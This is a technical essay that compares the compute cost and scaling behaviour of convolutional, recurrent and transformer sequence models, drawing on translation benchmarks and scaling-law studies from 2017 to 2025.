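With model width $d=1{,}024$ and filter width $k=2$, attention over $n=1{,}024$ positions takes $12nd^2$ FLOPs, or about 13 billion. The dilated stack needs ten layers at $4nd^2$ each, for a total of $40nd^2$, more than three times as much. But attention's compute per position grows linearly with the length of the text, while the stack's grows only logarithmically. The two are equal when $n/d=\log_2 n-2$, at about 11,800 positions, or at 12,288 if the stack is rounded up to 14 whole layers. Beyond that, the stack takes less compute. Changing the filter width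 would reduce the stack's compute by at most about 5%, because that compute is proportional to $k/\ln k$, which among whole numbers is lowest at $k=3$.

The crossing point also changes with the model's width. For the largest GPT-3 model, whose vectors have 12,288 numbers, it is near 191,000 positions.

Depthwise separable convolutions need far fewer FLOPs, because only the step that mixes features uses a $d\times d$ matrix. The step that mixes positions, a depthwise convolution, has just $k$ weights per feature. Together the two steps take $2knd+2nd^2$ FLOPs, nearly all of them from the matrix. With filters of width 2, a separable dilated stack and attention use the same number of FLOPs at about 4,096 positions.

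Width 2 is a poor choice for a separable stack, however, because wider filters add almost no compute and reduce the number of layers needed. Two layers of width 32 cover 1,024 positions. The table gives the compute at $d=1{,}024$ in units of $nd^2$, with the number of layers rounded up.

| Positions | Self-attention | Dilated, width 2 | Separable dilated, width 2 | Separable dilated, width 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
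| 1,024 | 12 | 40 | 20 | 4.1 |
| 4,096 | 24 | 48 | 24 | 6.2 |
| 16,384 | 72 | 56 | 28 | 6.2 |
| 65,536 | 264 | 64 | 32 | 8.3 |

Attention needs less compute to connect a thousand tokens only if the convolutional model uses ordinary convolutions or narrow filters. Compared with wide separable filters, attention needs about three times as much compute at 1,024 positions and more than that on longer sequences.

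These counts leave out the transformer's feed-forward layer and causal masking. Convolutional layers normally have a nonlinearity after each matrix, so the stack computes new features as it goes, while a transformer computes most of them in its feed-forward layer. Adding that layer's $16nd^2$ to attention's side narrows the gap at 1,024 positions to 28 against 40 and lowers the crossing point from 11,800 to about 6,900. With causal masking, half of the query-key pairs in a language model involve a later token, and a program that skips them saves $2n^2d$ FLOPs. Without the feed-forward layer, this saving raises the crossing point from 11,800 to about 25,900.

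Hardware runs attention more efficiently than depthwise convolutions, which do little arithmetic for the data they move. A depthwise filter of width 4 performs about 8 FLOPs and moves 4 bytes for each number it produces, or 2 FLOPs per byte, on chips that need around 300 to run at full speed. Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers*, found that such filters slowed a transformer's training by about 6%, although they add less than 0.1% to its arithmetic. *Pay Less Attention with Lightweight and Dynamic Convolutions* (2019) reported that the GPU convolution routines then available ran its filters slowly. On short sequences, it was faster to copy each filter into an $n\times n$ matrix that is zero outside a narrow band and multiply by that, which makes the computation quadratic in sequence length again.

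Finally, equal cost does not mean equal function, and only training runs can show how much attention's choice of what to read is worth.

### The 2017 translation results

Vaswani and colleagues compared the transformer with competing models on two standard translation tests, reporting BLEU scores and estimated training compute in FLOPs.

| Model | Sequence mixer | English-German | English-French | FLOPs, English-German | FLOPs, English-French |
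|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteNet | Dilated convolution | 23.75 | | | |
| Google's 2016 system (GNMT) | LSTM | 24.6 | 39.92 | $2.3\cdot10^{19}$ | $1.4\cdot10^{20}$ |
| ConvS2S | Convolution without dilation | 25.16 | 40.46 | $9.6\cdot10^{18}$ | $1.5\cdot10^{20}$ |
| Transformer, base | Self-attention | 27.3 | 38.1 | $3.3\cdot10^{18}$ | $3.3\cdot10^{18}$ |
| Transformer, big | Self-attention | 28.4 | 41.8 | $2.3\cdot10^{19}$ | $2.3\cdot10^{19}$ |

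Vaswani and colleagues reported an English-French score of 41.0 for the big model in the 2017 conference proceedings and 41.8 in a later version.

In English-German, the base transformer beat ConvS2S by 2.1 BLEU with about a third of the estimated compute. It also beat an ensemble of ConvS2S models, which scored 26.36 and used 23 times as much compute as the base transformer. In English-French, the base transformer scored 2.4 BLEU lower than ConvS2S but used a forty-fifth of the compute. The big transformer beat ConvS2S in English-French with about a sixth of the compute. None of these comparisons was at equal compute, since the transformer used less in all four, but it still scored higher in three.

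Vaswani and colleagues did not count operations directly but estimated FLOPs by multiplying the training time by the number of GPUs and an assumed sustained speed for each type of GPU, from 2.8 trillion FLOPs per second for Nvidia's K80 to 9.5 trillion for the P100. For the base transformer, 12 hours on eight P100s gives $3.3\cdot10^{18}$ FLOPs. Because the estimate includes time the chips spend waiting, it more closely reflects GPU time, adjusted for chip speed, than how much a network learns from each operation.

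A rough count puts the base model's training compute at $1.0\cdot10^{18}$ FLOPs, 30% of the published estimate. Training takes about six FLOPs per weight and token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. The model has 65 million weights. Since source tokens go through the encoder and target tokens through the decoder, each weight was applied to about 25,000 tokens in each of 100,000 updates. For the big model, the same method gives about 40% of the published estimate.

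This matters most for Google's LSTM system, since a recurrent network can easily leave a chip idle, and less for ConvS2S, which Gehring and colleagues designed to process all positions in parallel. ConvS2S would have used fewer operations than the base transformer on English-German only if it ran at about a tenth of the speed the estimate assumes. The transformer's advantage over ConvS2S is therefore probably real in FLOPs as well as in machine time.

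The advantage may not have come from attention, because the models also differed in their training methods and in the rest of the block. The base transformer benefited from two training techniques unrelated to attention. Removing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to prevent overfitting, lowered its score on the development set by 1.2 BLEU. Removing label smoothing, which discourages overconfident predictions, lowered it by 0.5. When Domhan later gave convolutions the transformer's other parts and the same training, they trailed the transformer by only 0.7 BLEU in English-German, a third of the gap between ConvS2S and the base transformer.

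### ByteNet, SliceNet and the need for dilation

ByteNet is the only model in the 2017 table with dilated convolutions, and the only one without any attention. Its decoder sits on top of its encoder, so the twentieth character of the German sentence is computed using the encoder's twentieth vector. This works because the lengths of English sentences and their German translations have a correlation above 0.96. Kalchbrenner and colleagues made the encoder's output 1.2 times as long as the English sentence to leave room for the longer German one. The convolutions must handle all differences in word order.

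Both halves of ByteNet had 30 blocks with filters of width 3, in six sets with dilations of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. ByteNet's low place in the table is partly misleading, because it read and wrote single characters. Google's LSTM system scored 24.61 with word pieces but only 22.62 with characters, 1.1 BLEU below ByteNet. As a language model, ByteNet's decoder needed 1.31 bits per character on a standard Wikipedia test, compared with 1.32 for the best recurrent network that Kalchbrenner and colleagues listed, although it could draw on only 315 characters, perhaps 50 or 60 words. Dilated convolutions without attention were therefore about as good as the best recurrent networks of the time at predicting characters over short spans.

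In *Depthwise Separable Convolutions for Neural Machine Translation*, Kaiser, Gomez and Chollet (2017) based SliceNet on ByteNet's design, but replaced the ordinary convolutions with separable ones and tested whether dilation was still useful. They argued that dilation had been used to save computation, and that it covers the input unevenly because stacked layers whose dilations share a common divisor use some positions much more than others. Separable filters need less computation, so SliceNet could use wide windows instead of dilation.

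SliceNet's basic unit is a module of four convolutional layers. The table shows the results after 250,000 updates on English-German. The third column is calculated from the filter widths and dilations.

| Dilations | Filter widths | Positions one module covers | Type | Weights (millions) | Loss per token | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 8 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 31 | Ordinary | 314 | 1.92 | 62.41 |
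| 1, 2, 4, 8 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 31 | Separable | 196 | 1.83 | 63.87 |
| 1, 1, 2, 4 | 3, 7, 7, 7 | 45 | Separable | 197 | 1.80 | 64.37 |
| 1, 1, 1, 2 | 3, 7, 15, 15 | 51 | Separable | 197 | 1.80 | 64.30 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3, 7, 15, 31 | 53 | Separable | 197 | 1.80 | 64.36 |

Making the convolutions separable improved accuracy by 1.5 points and removed more than a third of the weights. Dilation made no visible difference among the last three models, which cover similar spans. Kaiser and colleagues concluded that wide filters can replace dilation completely, and the table supports that for translation. It doesn't show that dilation is harmful, since the fully dilated model also covered a shorter span. All of these models had enough reach, because six encoder modules cover at least 181 tokens and a typical sentence has about 25. Dilation might still help in a language model that reads thousands of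 tokens.

Two larger SliceNet models, with about 350 million weights each, scored 25.5 and 26.1 BLEU. The better one slightly beat every earlier model in Kaiser and colleagues' comparison, but the base transformer, published in the same month, scored 27.3 with 65 million weights, less than a fifth as many. SliceNet and the transformer are better matched than ConvS2S and the transformer. Kaiser and Gomez worked on both models and had every reason to make SliceNet work, both models used the same code library, and SliceNet had residual connections, layer normalisation, sine and cosine position signals and attention to the source sentence. However, the published comparison doesn't include SliceNet's training compute, so even this result isn't at equal FLOPs.

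### Convolutions after the transformer

*An Empirical Evaluation of Generic Convolutional and Recurrent Networks for Sequence Modeling* (Bai, Kolter and Koltun, 2018) compared a simple convolutional design, the temporal convolutional network, with LSTMs and similar recurrent networks on tasks commonly used to test recurrent models. The convolutional network did better on a wide range of these tasks and had a longer effective memory. Bai and colleagues recommended convolutions as the "natural starting point" for new sequence problems. Their result weakens the case for LSTMs, but they did not compare convolutions with transformers, which were by then the main alternative.

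A stronger challenge came in 2019 from a team that included Michael Auli, one of the creators of ConvS2S. Their lightweight convolution is a depthwise convolution in which groups of features share one filter, and a softmax makes the weights in each filter positive and sum to one, as in attention. With vectors of 1,024 numbers and filters of width 7, an ordinary convolution has 7.3 million weights, a depthwise one has 7,168, and a lightweight one with 16 shared filters has 112.

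Dynamic convolutions compute new filters at every position, which is practical because each position needs only 112 filter weights. The matrix that produces these weights from the current token's vector has about 115,000 entries. Producing a full depthwise filter would require 7.3 million entries, as many as the ordinary convolution has weights.

*Pay Less Attention with Lightweight and Dynamic Convolutions* reported that lightweight convolutions could compete with the best self-attention models, even though their weights are the same at every position. The paper called this surprising, given the common belief that language tasks need content-based attention. For translation, the result agrees with Domhan's. However, these translation models replaced only the mixing of words within a sentence and kept attention to the source sentence, their main form of lookup.

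### Pretrained convolutions

By 2021 the usual method was to pretrain a large model on general text and then fine-tune it for each task. Nearly all such models were transformers, and in *Are Pre-trained Convolutions Better than Pre-trained Transformers?*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) suspected that the field was crediting the architecture with the benefits of pretraining. They replaced the self-attention in T5, Google's encoder-decoder transformer, with lightweight, dynamic or dilated convolutions, and kept the feed-forward layers, normalisation, residual connections and the decoder's attention to the encoder. Each model had about 230 million weights and trained on some 34 billion tokens of web text.

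The table shows accuracy in percent after pretraining and fine-tuning.

| Task | Transformer | Lightweight | Dilated | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (Civil Comments) | 81.16 | 81.47 | 81.67 | 81.83 |
| Toxic comments (Wikipedia) | 91.46 | 93.61 | 93.84 | 93.76 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 94.16 | 93.60 | 93.92 | 93.35 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 92.09 | 92.20 | 92.09 | 91.59 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 61.65 | 61.65 | 62.85 | 62.45 |
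| Type of question (TREC) | 93.60 | 93.60 | 94.20 | 92.40 |
| Topic of news article | 93.54 | 93.63 | 93.26 | 93.93 |

The best convolution beat the transformer on six of these seven tasks, but many of the margins are tiny. The dilated model led by 3 questions out of 500 on question types and by about 4 tweets out of 359 on tweets. On an eighth task, translating sentences into logical formulas, the convolutions scored 76.9% on new combinations of familiar words and the transformer 77.5%. These results suggest that the designs were equally good at these tasks and that convolutions benefit from pretraining too. The convolutions were also faster and needed fewer FLOPs at every length tested.

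In seven of the eight tasks, the model assigns one label to one piece of text, and the right label often depends on a few telling words. Tay and colleagues left two standard tests out of the main comparison and discussed them separately because convolutions did badly on them. On SQuAD, where a model must find the answer to a question in a passage, convolutions scored around 70 and transformers around 90 on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer. On MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, convolutions got about 75% right and transformers about 84%.

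Tay and colleagues' claim that the two texts cannot interact in a convolutional encoder seems too strong, at least for MultiNLI. Twelve layers of width 7 cover 73 tokens, more than a typical pair of sentences, so information can pass from one sentence to the other. The encoder more likely lacks a way to match a word in one sentence with a related word in the other wherever it occurs. Consistent with this, adding one layer of cross-attention to the encoder raised MultiNLI accuracy to about 83%, within a point of the transformer.

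Convolutions did as well as attention on tasks that didn't require comparing distant words and much worse on tasks that did, and a single attention layer removed nearly all of the difference. This is perhaps the clearest evidence from the convolutional studies for the direct-access view. It also suggests that a model needs far less attention than a transformer has.

### Losses at several sizes

A model of 230 million weights was already small in 2021. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained more than 100 models of ten designs, with 15 million to 40 billion weights, for the same number of updates on the same web text. Their results let us compare lightweight convolutions and transformers directly at equal compute.

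The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed to reach the same loss. The last column gives the transformer's estimated gain, found by interpolating between transformer sizes on a logarithmic scale of FLOPs to get the compute at which a transformer would reach the convolutional model's loss.

| Size | Transformer weights | Transformer loss | Lightweight convolution loss | Transformer's compute-equivalent gain |
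|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 16 million | 2.47 | 2.50 | 1.1 |
| Small | 60 million | 2.02 | 2.10 | 1.3 |
| Base | 223 million | 1.75 | 1.95 | 2.1 |
| Large | 738 million | 1.61 | 1.76 | 3.7 |
| XL | 2.9 billion | 1.49 | 1.75 | 6.8 |

At the smallest size the two designs performed nearly equally, which may be why small experiments so often found convolutions competitive. The gap widened with each increase in size, and the largest convolutional model only matched a transformer that used about a seventh of its compute. Dynamic convolutions did no better. Their largest version had a loss of 1.82 and used more than twice the compute of the large transformer. Tay and colleagues also fitted a straight line to performance against compute for each of the ten designs. The transformer had the steepest slope, at 0.54, compared with 0.32 for lightweight convolutions.

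A lead that grows with compute is hard to explain by timing or chips. Uneven tuning could still explain it, because all the models used training settings developed for T5. Something seems to have gone wrong with the largest convolutional model, which had nearly twice the compute of the next smaller one but improved the loss by only 0.01, while its SQuAD score fell from 76.3 to 72.9. The XL models are no deeper than the large ones and differ mainly in having wider feed-forward layers, which helped the transformer but apparently not the convolutions. Researchers with a stake in convolutions might have found a better way to enlarge them. Even without the XL models, though, the gain rises from 1.1 to 3.7.

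Dilation is missing from this study. **No large modern test of purely dilated convolutions appears to exist.** The 2021 comparison included a dilated model, but it was small and kept attention in its decoder. Its description lists filter widths of 4 to 31 but not the spacing between inputs. In their history of convolutional text models, Sieberling and colleagues cite dilated designs from 2016 to 2018, then turn to newer models with very long filters, whose main weakness is recall. The growing gap in the table could therefore partly reflect the short reach of lightweight filters as well as their lack of lookup, and dilation would fix only the short reach.

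### Synthetic languages on which convolutions scale faster

Convolutions can also scale better than attention when the data suit them. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) shows this mathematically and in experiments with artificial grammars.

Each grammar generates a sentence from the top down. It starts with one hidden symbol and replaces it with $s$ symbols, using one of that symbol's $m$ rules chosen at random. It replaces each new symbol in the same way, and after $L$ rounds the sentence has $s^L$ tokens. Each level has its own vocabulary of $v$ symbols. No two symbols can produce the same group, so a reader who knows the rules can work back from the tokens to the hidden symbols. The network has to predict the last token from all the others.

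To do this well, it has to discover the hidden symbols, and the only clues are correlations between the last token and groups of earlier tokens. These correlations weaken with every level that separates them. Cagnetta and colleagues calculated how many training sentences a network needs before the correlations that reveal $\ell$ levels stand out from the noise:

$$P_\ell^{\text{transformer}}\approx\frac{v\,m^{2\ell+1}}{1-f},\qquad P_\ell^{\text{convolution}}\approx\frac{v\,m^{\ell+2}}{1-f},\qquad f=\frac{m}{v^{s-1}}$$

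Here $f$ is the share of all possible symbol groups that the grammar uses. The convolutional network needs less because it applies the same filter everywhere. Once it learns to recognise a hidden symbol next to the last token, where the correlation is strongest, it can recognise that symbol at every position and use it to find the next level. According to this theory, the transformer has to detect each level from the raw tokens, whose correlations are weaker.

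Each further level multiplies the excess loss (the loss above the lowest achievable value) by $f$. One experiment used $v=16$, $m=4$ and $s=2$, so $f=1/4$. To cut the excess loss to a quarter, the transformer needs 16 times as much data and the convolutional network needs 4 times as much. In general, the exponent that relates loss to data is twice as large for the convolutional network. The measured training curves agreed with both predictions.

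To test whether the shared filters were the cause, Cagnetta and colleagues trained a network with the same local connections but separate weights at each position. It kept up with the convolutional network for the two easiest levels, then slowed to the transformer's rate. This is good evidence that sharing filters helps convolutional networks, but a lack of sharing explains the transformer's slower rate less well, since a transformer also applies the same matrices at every position. Its learned position vectors, or the need to learn which tokens form a group, may stop it from reusing what it has learned.

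The comparison favoured convolutions in other ways. The filters were exactly as wide as the grammar's groups and did not overlap, so each layer corresponded to one level of the grammar. The transformers had attention layers but no feed-forward layers. In the experiments, every sentence had 16 tokens and a tree of the same shape. In English, the subject of a sentence may have two words or twenty, so a fixed grid of filters can't line up with every phrase. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that trees of varying shape might suit attention better. Their result shows that the transformer's better scaling on web text depends on the structure of the data, not only on the architecture.

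### Convolutions inside transformers

Convolutions suit some of the structure in real text, since much of a word's meaning depends on its neighbours. Sieberling and colleagues give the example of "the old can opener" and "the old can swim", in which the last word determines how the three before it fit together. Attention can capture this using position information, but it has no built-in preference for nearby words, so the team kept attention and added short convolutions to it.

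Their layer is a dynamic convolution of width 4, with a separate filter for every feature:

$$y_t=\sum_{j=0}^{3}w_j^{(t)}\odot x_{t-j}$$

The network computes the weights $w^{(t)}$ from the vector at position $t$ and adds the result $y$ to the queries, keys and values before attention uses them. A key can then describe a short phrase instead of a single token. In a simpler version of this idea, Olsson and colleagues had mixed each key with the previous one, which let a one-layer transformer complete repeated sequences.

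Sieberling and colleagues trained models with 150 million to 2 billion weights on about 50 tokens per weight and fitted curves of loss against compute. Adding convolutions to the queries, keys and values gave a compute-equivalent gain of 1.33 over an ordinary transformer, or 1.30 and 1.34 under other ways of counting FLOPs. Adding a convolution after every matrix multiplication in the block gave a gain of 1.60. The table shows the perplexity of the 2-billion-weight models on held-out web text.

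| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 11.71 |
| Transformer with a wider feed-forward layer | 11.67 |
| With fixed convolutions on queries, keys and values | 11.50 |
| With dynamic convolutions on queries, keys and values | 11.24 |
| With dynamic convolutions after every matrix | 10.95 |

The wider feed-forward layer adds about as many weights as the dynamic convolutions but hardly helps, so the gain doesn't come from size alone. The benefit is smaller when measured in training time, because the convolutions slow training by about 8% when applied to queries, keys and values and by 22% to 25% when they follow every matrix. This reduces both gains to roughly a factor of 1.2.

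In the 2022 scaling study, the Evolved Transformer, an earlier hybrid of convolutions and attention found by automated search, did slightly better than the ordinary transformer at the smallest size but worse at the largest, with a loss of 1.55 against 1.49. The dynamic convolutions, by contrast, still helped at 2 billion weights, and in a model with 7 billion weights that uses about 1 billion for each token. Sieberling and colleagues caution that these results do not establish the same saving for the largest models.

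Much of the gain may come from rescaling features according to the input rather than from convolution. In tests with 300 million weights, dynamic filters of width 4 lowered perplexity from 19.12 to 18.10. Filters of width 1, which rescale features but cannot move information between positions, lowered it to 18.42, about two-thirds of the improvement. The convolutions also did not reliably improve retrieval from long texts. On RULER, which tests whether a model can find or track items in a long text (4,096 tokens here), the 2-billion-weight transformer averaged 42.5%. Adding dynamic convolutions after every matrix raised this to 46.1%, but adding them only to queries, keys and values lowered it to 40.1%.

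## Recurrent networks against transformers at equal compute

Comparing networks at equal FLOPs instead of equal training time removes the LSTM's disadvantage of having to process each sequence one token at a time. If parallel training were the transformer's only advantage, an LSTM and a transformer trained with the same number of FLOPs would reach about the same loss. Any gap between them must have another cause, such as lookup by content, the other parts of the transformer block, or better tuning.

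Even at equal FLOPs, the faster design tends to be better tuned, because researchers can try more settings on a network that trains in a day than on one that trains in a week. Better tuning could explain a steady lead for the transformer, but would not easily explain one that grows with compute.

### A recurrent translator with the transformer's training methods

Chen and colleagues suspected in 2018 that much of the transformer's lead in translation came from the "bag of tricks" published with it. They took Google's 2016 LSTM translator and added layer normalisation inside each LSTM, four attention heads over the source instead of one, label smoothing, and a learning rate that starts low and rises. They also made the GPUs update the weights together instead of independently. The resulting model, RNMT+, has six bidirectional LSTM layers in the encoder and eight LSTM layers in the decoder.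 It has 379 million weights, compared with 375 million in their implementation of the big transformer.

| Model | English-French BLEU | English-German BLEU | FLOPs per sentence pair, forward pass (billions) | Sentence pairs per second on each GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's 2016 system | 38.95 | 24.67 | | |
| ConvS2S | 39.49 | 25.01 | 15.7 | 80 |
| Transformer, base | 39.43 | 27.26 | 6.2 | 160 |
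| Transformer, big | 40.73 | 27.94 | 31.2 | 50 |
| RNMT+ | 41.00 | 28.49 | 28.1 | 30 |

Multiplying the FLOPs per sentence pair by the number of passes through the data gives a measure of training compute. RNMT+ needed 8.5 passes for English-French and 24.6 for English-German, while the big transformer needed 8.3 and 26.9. By this measure, RNMT+ used 8% less compute for English-French and 18% less for English-German, and scored slightly higher on both.

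The order reverses when compute is measured in GPU time. Both models took about five days to train on English-French, but RNMT+ used 32 GPUs and the transformer used 16. On English-German, RNMT+ took about 1.7 times as many GPU-hours. The recurrent network learned at least as much from each operation, but each GPU performed only about half as many operations per second. Parallel training therefore cut GPU time roughly in half for translation, which is consistent with the speed tests of single QRNN layers.

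Chen and colleagues also removed the added methods one at a time. Without label smoothing, RNMT+ lost 0.7 BLEU and the transformer lost 0.2. With a single attention head, RNMT+ lost 0.6 and the transformer lost 0.9. Without layer normalisation, neither model trained stably. When the GPUs updated separately, RNMT+ lost 1.3 BLEU and the transformer's training failed. Several of these effects are larger than the difference between the two architectures, so if only one model uses the new methods, a comparison mostly measures the effect of those methods.

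RNMT+ could still look up any source word through attention. When Chen and colleagues combined the encoder of one model with the decoder of the other, a transformer encoder with an LSTM decoder scored 41.12 on English-French, and an LSTM encoder with a transformer decoder scored 39.92. The LSTM was the better decoder, and decoding is the part of translation most like language modeling. But the models translated single sentences, so the decoder had little earlier text to remember.

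### Early and late tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) compared LSTMs and transformers with equal numbers of weights, excluding token and position embeddings. Both were trained on web pages with a context of 1,024 tokens. Equal weights mean roughly equal compute per token, because both networks use each weight once per token. The transformer also compares positions with each other, but this took a small share of the arithmetic in most of the study's models.

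The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context as well as transformers of the same size, and fell behind only on later tokens, where a model could benefit from text further back. This pattern is more informative than an average across positions, because a poor block or poor training settings should hurt an LSTM everywhere, including at the start, where a transformer has almost nothing to look up.

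The cause could be that the LSTM's state was too small or that the LSTM didn't learn what to keep in it. Loss fell faster with token position in larger transformers, which Kaplan and colleagues interpret as a sign that larger models are better at picking up patterns quickly. If LSTMs don't improve in the same way, the transformer's lead should grow with model size.

### A gap that grows with compute

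Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how the lead changes with compute. They trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million weights and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million on the same web text, and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. They also trained a "retro" transformer, in which they reversed four later improvements to approximate the 2017 recipe. For each design they fitted a curve to the lowest loss reached at each level of compute:

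$$L-1.9=A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $C$ is the training compute in FLOPs, and 1.9 is the estimated lowest loss any model can reach on this text. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly the excess loss, $L - 1.9$, shrinks as compute increases.

| Model | $A$ | $\alpha$ | Fall in excess loss when compute doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 | 4.5% |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 | 6.0% |
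| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 | 6.2% |

At an excess loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer. At 2.5, it needed 29 times as much. Setting the two curves equal shows why the gap widens. If $C$ is the LSTM's compute, the transformer's compute-equivalent gain is

$$\text{gain}(C)\propto C^{\,1-\alpha_{\text{LSTM}}/\alpha_{\text{transformer}}}\approx C^{0.28}$$

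so every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the gap by about 1.9. Gundlach and colleagues put the gap at about 77 at the compute levels of 2017. By 2023 levels, $1.3\cdot10^{22}$ FLOPs, they estimate that the LSTM would need 352 times as much compute as a retro transformer, even one with the less efficient balance of model size and data that developers used around 2020.

The retro transformer's exponent is close to the modern one's, and the four later improvements together gave a gain of only 1.33. If the curves hold, nearly all the growth in the gap comes from the change from the LSTM to the 2017 design. One would expect such growth if attention itself were responsible. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Droppo and Elibol that found a similar difference in exponents in speech models, but they also cite other studies that found exponents changed little between architectures.

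#### The one-layer LSTM

The LSTM in this comparison had a single layer at every size and grew only in width, while the transformers kept a fixed ratio of width to depth, which gave the largest one 16 layers. Gundlach and colleagues used one layer because earlier work had found one-layer LSTMs competitive at about 10 million weights, and in their own runs a second layer made the results worse and the exponent smaller. But their LSTM lacked the feed-forward layers and residual connections that let a transformer benefit from depth.

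The vocabulary makes the imbalance worse. With 50,257 tokens and vectors of 384 numbers, the table of token vectors takes up 19.3 million of the largest LSTM's 20.5 million weights, leaving only 1.2 million for the LSTM layer. The largest transformer uses vectors of 256 numbers, so its table has 12.9 million weights, and its blocks have about 16 million. At these sizes, scoring the vocabulary takes about 94% of the LSTM's arithmetic, and widening the model increases that arithmetic as well as the size of the recurrent layer. Part of the difference in exponents may therefore reflect how the models were enlarged rather than how they mix information between positions.

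The training sequences were also short, at 128 tokens each. The LSTM's error signal reached back through at most 32 tokens, a common way to save memory, while the transformer could learn from all 128. This limit put the LSTM at a disadvantage in training, but the short sequences also gave attention few chances to retrieve information from far back, so the gap could be larger on longer texts.

Extrapolation also makes these estimates less reliable. At six FLOPs per weight and token, the largest LSTM took about $10^{17}$ FLOPs to train. According to the fitted curve, an LSTM reaches an excess loss of 2.5 only near $10^{18}$ FLOPs, so even the 29-fold figure seems to depend on some extrapolation. The figure of 77 extends the curve a few hundredfold, and the estimate for 2023 extends it more than a hundred-thousandfold. Small errors in the exponents matter a great deal over such distances. Gundlach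 and colleagues estimated a total gain of 3,360 from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023. When they varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction, keeping the loss at $10^{16}$ FLOPs fixed, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860.

They also concede that better settings for the LSTM could narrow the gap or change how it grows. For example, removing the dropout that earlier LSTM researchers recommended for small data sets lowered a small LSTM's loss on the web text from 6.5 to 5.9. The field took years to learn how to scale up transformers, and they found very little published work on doing the same for LSTMs.

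#### Other estimates of the gain

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the transformer's gain from published results. They collected the perplexities of about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, including 103 transformers, and fitted a formula that predicts loss from model size, data and year. In this fit, being a transformer lowers the reducible part of the loss by 4.6%. Because loss falls slowly as compute grows, achieving the same reduction through compute alone would take 7.2 times as much (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7).

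This estimate gives little evidence about whether the gap grows with scale, because the formula multiplies the loss by the same factor at every scale and so cannot represent a steeper curve for transformers. It also does not control for context length, and Ho and colleagues note that tests on longer texts might show a larger gain. Gundlach and colleagues attribute an estimate of 60 to Ho and colleagues, but the March 2024 version of Ho's paper gives 7.2. A factor of 61 appears there only for an earlier comparison by Hernandez and Brown, in which a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 recurrent translator.

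Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had proposed that some improvements, including the transformer, help only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues report the Sanderson group's estimate of the transformer's gain as 20 to 50 at around $10^{19}$ FLOPs. Sanderson and colleagues observe that every scale-dependent improvement they analysed changes the attention mechanism, though they say the cause is unclear. Their other example of a scale-dependent improvement, the mixture of experts, uses only some of a model's weights for each token. It fits the pattern badly, because these models usually split the feed-forward layer into experts and leave attention unchanged, and Shazeer's 2017 version was used between LSTM layers.

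All the estimates put the transformer at several times the efficiency of the recurrent networks used in practice, but they don't establish how much of that gap was due to recurrence.

### xLSTM: lower loss at every budget

Two studies from 2025 found recurrent models that beat transformers. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, tested a descendant of the LSTM, designed by a group around Sepp Hochreiter, the LSTM's co-inventor. The version in the study replaces the LSTM's vector memory with a matrix:

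$$S_t=f_t\,S_{t-1}+i_t\,v_t k_t^{T}$$

The key $k_t$, the value $v_t$ and the gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ depend on the layer's current input but not on the previous state, so the recurrence is linear and the network can train in parallel. The recurrence is the 1991 fast-weight rule with an input gate and a forget gate, so it is closer to linear attention than to the 1997 LSTM. Feed-forward layers alternate with the recurrent ones, as in a transformer.

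Beck and colleagues did 672 training runs, 380 with xLSTM and 292 with a transformer modelled on Llama 2. The models had 80 million to 7 billion weights and trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens, with a context of 8,192 tokens in the main experiments. The largest runs used $8.5\cdot10^{22}$ FLOPs, several hundred thousand times the compute of Gundlach and colleagues' largest models. xLSTM had a lower loss than the transformer at every compute budget.

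xLSTM's advantage seems to come from sequence mixing that takes less compute, not from learning more per weight. Beck and colleagues varied model size at fixed compute budgets to find the best size for each budget. When they plotted the loss of these best models against their size, xLSTMs and transformers fell close to the same line. The best xLSTM for a given budget was larger, because its sequence mixer used fewer FLOPs and left more for the rest of the model.

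Context length matters a great deal for this result. By the earlier operation counts, a transformer block uses $24nd^2$ FLOPs on its matrices and $4n^2d$ on comparing positions. With 8,192 tokens and vectors of 1,024 numbers, the comparisons take 57% of the arithmetic, or 40% if the program skips the masked pairs. With vectors of 4,096 numbers, about the width of a 7-billion-weight model, they take 25% or 14%. A mixer that needs much less compute can therefore save about half the total in a small model but only about a fifth in a large one. Beck and colleagues repeated the fixed-budget runs with contexts of 2,048 and 16,384 tokens. xLSTM outperformed the transformer at both lengths, as it had at 8,192. The best transformer for a given compute budget shrank sharply as the context grew, while the best xLSTM stayed about the same size.

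If xLSTM leads only because it mixes tokens with less compute, its lead should shrink as models grow, and the fitted exponents are weak evidence that it does. With 22 training tokens per weight, loss fell with compute at an exponent of 0.050 for the transformer and 0.047 for xLSTM. If these exponents are exact, xLSTM's saving in compute shrinks by about a seventh with every tenfold increase in compute. The difference between them is small enough to be noise, and it is much smaller than the difference between 0.067 and 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues found for the plain LSTM.

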